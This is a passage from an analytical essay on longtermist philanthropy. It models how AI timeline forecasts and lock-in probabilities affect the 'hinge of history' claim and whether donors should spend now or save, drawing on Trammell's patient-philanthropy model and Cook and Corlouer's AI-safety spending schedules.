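The next table shows how much the change in forecasts matters by itself. It uses the low, middle and high values of p from the section on forecasts, and the 33% that Karnofsky's 2021 forecasts imply. The three columns use the sceptical, middle and confident values of l and u from the previous section, with b at 0.1%. H again covers only the comparison with later people, and the results are illustrative.

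| p | Sceptical (l = 5%, u = 18%) | Middle (l = 25%, u = 48%) | Confident (l = 50%, u = 81%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.19% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| 33% (2021) | 0.37% | 4.1% | 14% |
| 60% (late 2026, middle) | 0.58% | 7.2% | 24% |
| 95% (late 2026, high) | 0.86% | 11% | 38% |

Going from the 2021 forecast to the high forecast for late 2026 multiplies the results by between 2.3 and 2.8. Going from the sceptical to the confident column, with p at 60%, multiplies them by about 42. The answer therefore depends much more on what AI is assumed to do once it arrives than on how five years of progress have changed the forecast. Further increases in the forecast will matter even less, because p can't rise above 100%.

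In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill gave his impression that many of the longtermists he knew would put the probability of the hinge claim above 30%. If they had relied only on AI by 2050, with p at a third as in the 2021 forecast, l × u would have had to be at least 90%, which requires near certainty about both lock-in and influence. With p at 95%, as in the high forecast, l × u would need to be only about 32%. Their claim was about the most influential time in all of history, for which the confident value of u is 65%. Combined with an l of 50%, this gives 31% at the high forecast, compared with 11% at the 2021 forecast. Somebody with confident views about AI could therefore now reach a probability that used to be very hard to justify.

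Someone who can't decide between the columns should average the results, not the values of l and u. If they give equal weight to the sceptical and confident views and put p at 60%, the average of 0.58% and 24% is about 12%. Averaging the inputs first would give an l of 27.5%, a u of 49.5% and a P(H) of only 8.2%. That is too low because the high values of l and u go together in this example, and averaging each separately removes that link.

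Averaging also shows that the posterior can be low only if the confident view gets very little weight. If the sceptical and confident columns are the only alternatives, an averaged posterior of 1% means the confident column gets less than 2% of the weight when p is 60%, and at most about 0.4% when p is 95%.

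## What the probability means for spending now or saving

A donor needs a model of when to give before they can turn a probability for the hinge claim into advice. MacAskill uses a model from the economist Philip Trammell, who studies whether altruists should invest their money for decades or centuries before spending it.

### Trammell's model

As MacAskill describes the model, the good a donor does at a given time depends on how much they spend, how quickly the returns to spending diminish, and a scale factor for the influence of that time. The model also includes a discount rate, δ, which is the yearly chance that saved money becomes worthless through pre-emption (extinction or lock-in), theft or value drift, where a fund's later trustees stop pursuing its founder's goals. The discount rate does not imply that later lives matter less.

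Let x(t) be the amount spent t years from now, and s(t) the influence of that time. The donor's total expected good is then

∫ e^(−δt) × s(t) × x(t)^(1−η) / (1−η) dt

The number η sets how fast returns diminish. If η is 0, doubling the money doubles the good it does. If η is 1, the logarithm of x replaces the last part of the formula, and each doubling of the money adds the same amount of good.

When influence is constant and savings earn a return r, the best plan is to spend this much at time t for each unit of starting money:

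c(t) = (rη − r + δ)/η × e^((r − δ)t/η)

*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives this formula, crediting the original result to Ramsey in 1928 and this version to Trammell. The fraction at the front is the share of the fund to spend each year. With a 5% return and a δ of 1%, the share is 3% if η is 2 and 1% if η is 1. If η is 0.8, the share drops to zero, and waiting always looks better than spending.

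With η at 1, the share is δ, whatever the return on investment. A higher return means more money later, but each unit then does proportionately less good. Trammell recommended this share as a rule of thumb for ordinary times in an interview with 80,000 Hours (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris 2020, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to…*). He roughly estimated that effective altruists were spending about 5% of their assets a year, which he thought was a little too fast.

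With η still at 1, the best plan divides the budget among times in proportion to their influence, after discounting. If δ is 1% and influence is constant, the next 20 years get 18% of the budget. If those years are ten times as influential as all later ones, they get 69%. Under this plan, even a donor who is certain of living at such a time would save almost a third of the money.

The choice between spending and saving also depends on other donors. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) finds that a patient donor who shares a cause with less patient ones often does best to invest everything until rich enough to subsidise the others' future spending. He concludes that patient donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. In the discussion of *Phil Trammell*, an EA Forum post about his work, he estimated that getting that rich would take about fifty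 years if there were one other donor with the same amount of money and ordinary impatience. For a cause as broad as raising human consumption, it might take a thousand years, and the fund would probably not survive that long. Waiting could still be the best policy in expectation, because the rare fund that survived would be so rich.

### How much more influential the present has to be

MacAskill calculates that money saved for 200 years at 5% a year would grow by a factor of 1.05^200, or about 17,000, while its share of the world economy, growing at 1% a year, would rise by a factor of 1.01^200, or about 7.3. If nothing goes wrong and returns to spending don't diminish, spending now is justified only if the present is more influential than 2226 by one of these factors.

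The figure of 17,000 applies if doing a given amount of good costs the same in both years, after inflation. The figure of 7.3 applies if donors compete with other people over the outcome, as lobbyists do when a country writes a constitution. Deciding who controls advanced AI would be a contest of this kind, so the smaller figure seems more relevant to lock-in.

Trammell thinks returns stay ahead of the cost of doing good mainly because people are impatient. They care less about their own distant future than about the present, and less about their descendants than about themselves, so they will pay a patient lender to have money now. In one of his examples, a 100-year lease on land costs about 90% as much as owning the land outright, so someone who buys a plot and leases it out for a century pays only about 10% of the price to control it after that.

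Expected disasters can raise returns as well. If everyone knew there was a 1% chance of extinction each year, investors would demand a return about one percentage point higher, which would roughly compensate a patient donor for the risk. So donors can't add every danger to δ and assume that the return stays the same.

In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) imagines a donor who gives $10 billion to poor people, who invest it themselves at 7% a year. If the recipients would rather spend the money, a donor who saves it for their families' sake needs a reason to overrule them. This is a good objection to delaying gifts to people alive today, but it is weaker when the money is meant to reduce risks to people who can't yet express a preference.

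The next table illustrates how losses and diminishing returns change the required factor after 200 years. The loss rate is the yearly chance that the fund loses everything, and "diminishing" means the good done rises with the square root of the money (an η of 0.5).

| Loss rate per year | 5% return | 5% return, diminishing | Share of economy | Share of economy, diminishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
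| 0% | 17,293 | 132 | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5% | 6,346 | 48 | 2.7 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 2,317 | 18 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| 2% | 304 | 2.3 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

If what matters is the fund's share of the economy, a loss rate of 1% a year cancels the benefit of waiting, so spending now is better even if the present is no more influential than 2226. With diminishing returns, a loss rate of 0.5% a year is enough.

Trammell tentatively estimates the combined rate of theft and value drift at half a percent a year. He based this on what he called a cursory look at institutions that were meant to last a long time and had fairly clear goals. They tended to survive for about 200 years before drifting. Some medieval religious orders began with vows of poverty and had palaces two centuries later. Benjamin Franklin left money for Boston and Philadelphia to invest for a few hundred years, but Philadelphia seems to have spent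 its share after about a century, and Boston put its share into bonds with low returns.

The loss rate may also rise as a fund grows. Trammell described the waqfs, charitable trusts under Islamic law, which by his recollection came to own roughly a tenth to a quarter of the economies of Egypt, Persia and the Ottoman Empire. They lasted a long time, but expropriation or the First World War eventually ended them. In another case, a man set up a trust meant to pay out to his descendants after a thousand years. His children sued, arguing in part that the trust would take over the world, and the judge gave them the money.

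Uncertainty about these rates makes saving look better. Trammell compared a sure annual return of 5% with an equal chance of 0% or 10%. Over a century, the sure return multiplies money by about 130, while the gamble multiplies it by about 6,900 on average, almost entirely because of the 10% case. Uncertainty about loss rates has a similar effect. A fund with an equal chance of a 0% or 1% annual loss rate has a 57% chance of surviving for 200 years, compared with 37% if the rate is known to be 0.5%. But Howie Lempel, one of the interviewers, pointed out that a fund is richest in the lucky cases, so an extra dollar does the least good in those cases.

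### Why the probability doesn't settle the choice

Even someone who is certain that we live at the most influential time may do more good by saving. If the present is 10% more influential than any later time, but a fund can reliably multiply its money by 2.7, the money does more good later. Spending now can also be the better choice when we certainly don't live at the most influential time, because that time might be a million years away and no fund could last that long.

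Greg Lewis made the second point in the comments on MacAskill's 2019 post. MacAskill incorporated it into the 1,000-year version of the hinge claim. But he warned against being certain that no fund can last longer than 1,000 years, because a fund that did might own a significant fraction of the world's wealth.

His warning can be checked with the figures above. A fund that has a 0.5% chance each year of losing everything has a 0.7% chance of surviving for a thousand years. If it survives and its return stays one percentage point above economic growth, its share of the economy will have grown about 21,000-fold. The expected gain is still about 140-fold after accounting for the chance of losing everything. A fund that began with a millionth of the world economy would own about 2% of it if it survived, though governments might not allow that.

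Trammell doesn't appear to have published a probability for the hinge claim, but he said in the interview that spending now rather than in the distant future requires only that this be the most important of the next ten or so centuries, because theft and value drift limit how long a fund can wait. He wasn't sure that this century meets even that test. He also said that an influential century isn't enough to justify spending *this year*. If influence stayed high for the next 400 years, he would still invest, because there would be far more money to spend in year 350. The case for spending heavily now requires the next ten years or so to be far more influential than the years that follow.

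We can express this as a comparison between two probabilities. Let h be the chance that the decisive time is now, and f the chance that it comes later but within the fund's reach. Suppose that money does very little good at any other time, that the trustees will recognise the decisive time when it comes, and that savings will have grown by a factor of G after allowing for losses. Spending now is better if

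h > f × G

Suppose someone raises h from one in a million to 1%. With G at 2.7, they should now spend if f is below 0.37%, but they should still save if f is 10%. Whether the rise changes their decision therefore depends on what they believe about the next few centuries. A low h does not by itself favor saving, because f may be even lower.

This helps to explain why MacAskill's advice in 2019 was milder than his arithmetic would suggest. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he found it plausible that longtermists should put significant resources into whatever would be best if the hinge claim were true, whether they give it a probability of 30% or 0.1%. He thought the probability mainly affects how they divide resources between that work and strategies such as saving or building a movement.

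*Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* goes further, tentatively recommending that both "patient" and "urgent" longtermists spend rather than save. It is slightly more in favour of saving by urgent longtermists than by patient ones. Someone who expects the decisive moment in fifteen years, for example, may well want to have money available when it comes.

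### Saving when AI may arrive by 2050

AI timelines affect the choice most directly through δ. Suppose that savings become useless as soon as transformative AI arrives, that influence is otherwise constant, and that returns to spending don't diminish. A unit saved at 5% from the end of 2026 to the end of 2050 grows to 1.05^24, or 3.23 units. If p is the probability that transformative AI arrives by then, the expected value of saving the unit is 3.23 × (1 − p), which is 1.61 units if p is 50%, 0.97 if p is 70% and 0.32 if p is 90%. Saving and spending are equally good when p is 1 − 1/3.23, or about 69%.

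The middle forecast of 60% favors saving, which has an expected value of 1.29 units. Under the high forecast of 95%, saving has an expected value of only 0.16 units.

Those figures assume that the donor waits until 2050 whatever happens, and the answer can reverse if the wait is shorter. The curve fitted earlier to Erdil's forecasts has a 20% chance that AI arrives within two years and a 50% chance that it arrives within 14. Someone who saves for two years has an expected 1.10 × 0.8, or 0.88 units. After 14 years they roughly break even, with 0.99, and after 24 years they have 1.32. On this forecast, saving for a little while is worse than spending now or waiting for decades. The early part of the curve depends on an assumption about its shape, but any forecast with a high chance of AI in the next few years counts against a short delay.

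An AI boom could raise returns well above 5%. The table shows the value of p at which saving until 2050 breaks even.

| Annual return | One unit grows to | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.61 | 38% |
| 5% | 3.23 | 69% |
| 10% | 9.85 | 90% |
| 20% | 79.5 | 98.7% |

Saving would seem better than spending now, even at the high forecast, if the money earned 20% a year in the futures where AI hasn't arrived by 2050. The calculation counts only those futures, because it assumes the money is useless if AI arrives by then. But high returns would mostly come in the futures where AI does arrive, since it is hard to imagine AI companies earning their investors 20% a year for 24 years without building transformative AI. If progress stalls, their shares could fall, and the return might be closer to 2%.

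That assumption may be too strong. If p is 90%, saving until 2050 breaks even if a unit saved now is worth 0.75 units once AI has arrived. If a boom had multiplied the investment by ten, each dollar would need to keep only 7.5% of its present usefulness. Trammell suggested that AI could make saved money more useful, by finding better things to do with it, and safer, by protecting property and keeping institutions faithful to their goals. He also suggested that AI could instead make everyone so rich that philanthropy has little left to do. Cook, who has modelled spending on AI safety, guesses that capital most likely won't be useful after superintelligence, and therefore favours donating faster.

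Much of this disagreement is about l, the chance that AI leads to lock-in. Treating savings as useless after AI arrives amounts to setting l at 100%. If savings instead lose their value only when there is a lock-in, then with p at 95% and l at 50%, the money has a 52.5% chance of still mattering in 2050, and a unit saved is worth 1.69. With l at 25%, it is worth 2.46. Saving is then better than spending now, even though AI is almost certain to arrive.

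But these figures are still based on constant influence, the less plausible of the two assumptions. If people can steer a lock-in only beforehand, money spent before AI arrives may do much more good than money spent afterwards. In the case with l at 50%, it would have to do only 1.7 times as much good for spending now to be better than saving. Crowding also favours spending now. If new donors reduce the good done by each unit of money by 5% a year, this cancels the 5% return, and any chance of lock-in then makes spending now the better choice.

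Donors in 2035 should know more about which companies, governments and methods matter, which is a reason to save. Nobody seems to have measured whether this effect is larger than the one that favors spending now. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which argues for saving when the money is for other causes, says there is no simple model or empirical finding for how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

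Trammell thought in 2020 that if transformative AI is coming soon, there is an important and fleeting opportunity to spend. If it is more than a decade away, he thought it was again unclear whether to spend now or save.

### Models of spending on AI safety

The break-even calculation leaves out diminishing returns, so it treats the choice as one between spending everything and saving everything. Under Trammell's rule of thumb, a donor with diminishing returns spends a share δ of their money each year. If savings become useless when AI arrives, δ is the yearly chance that AI arrives, plus something for theft and drift. A p of 60% by 2050 corresponds to a constant chance of 3.7% a year, and a p of 95% to 11.7%. So with p at 60%, this donor should spend about 4% a year, whereas under the break-even calculation they would save everything until 2050.

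*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a more detailed model. A single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and divides it each year between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is when AGI arrives. The chance of a good outcome rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps little at first, then a great deal, then little again. Cook and Corlouer use the model to find the spending schedule with the highest chance of success.

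The table shows the approximate share of its money that the funder should spend each year, averaged over 2022 to 2030. The results depend on the median date for AGI and on how hard it is to make AGI go well.

| Difficulty | AGI around 2030 | AGI around 2040 | AGI around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% a year, and in some cases up to 35%. Actual spending at the time was at most 3%.

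A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is close, but more saving if it is decades away. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. A funder facing a hard problem gains little until it has done a great deal of preparation, and with enough time it can first build up enough money to reach the steep part of the curve.

Spending at the wrong rate matters much more when AGI is close. The best schedule does 39% better than spending a steady 4% a year if AGI is due around 2030 and the problem is of medium difficulty, but less than 2% better if AGI is due around 2050 and the problem is hard.

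In 2022, the median dates in the table's 2030 and 2040 columns were eight and 18 years away. Erdil's median of 2040 is now 14 years away, so it falls between those columns. Lifland and colleagues forecast shorter timelines than any in the table.

The model also includes a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when the funder knows it is coming and can spend its remaining money. Compared with no alarm, the result is 36% better if the funder can spend 10% of its money in a six-month alarm, and 56% better if it can spend 20% over a year. In this model, an alarm also raised the best rate of spending beforehand. Last-minute money may achieve less than it seems, because some work has to happen in order. Wiblin and colleagues discussed this problem, comparing it to a builder who can't start on the top floor before finishing the ground floor. A research field that needs ten years to train people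 and test ideas can't do it in six months, however much money it gets.

Some of the model's inputs are out of date. Cook and Corlouer assumed that the money available was growing by 20% a year and that this rate would fall to 8.5% over the next decade. They published in October 2022 and named the FTX Foundation as one of the main funders. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, went bankrupt less than three weeks later. Cook and Corlouer also tested lower growth and found that the best rate of spending fell but stayed above the rate at which funders were spending.

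*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a different model and finds much lower rates, with the best rate never above 5% a year, even if AGI comes soon. It concludes that short timelines "maybe" mean spending faster, and says that its model isn't correct. Since the other model recommends up to 35%, the best rate clearly depends on more than timelines. Assumptions about diminishing returns and about what preparation can achieve may matter just as much.

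*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule on AI risk interventions?* (Cook 2022) uses an extension of the first model to estimate how much a funder loses by planning for the wrong timeline. A funder who was nearly certain of medium timelines, and then becomes nearly certain of short ones, does 40% better by switching to the new best schedule. If the funder's view changes from short to medium timelines instead, the gain from switching is 20%. These results suggest that a funder who can't decide between the two timelines should lean towards spending faster. They don't prove that spending too slowly is twice as bad as spending too fast, because the two percentages have different baselines.
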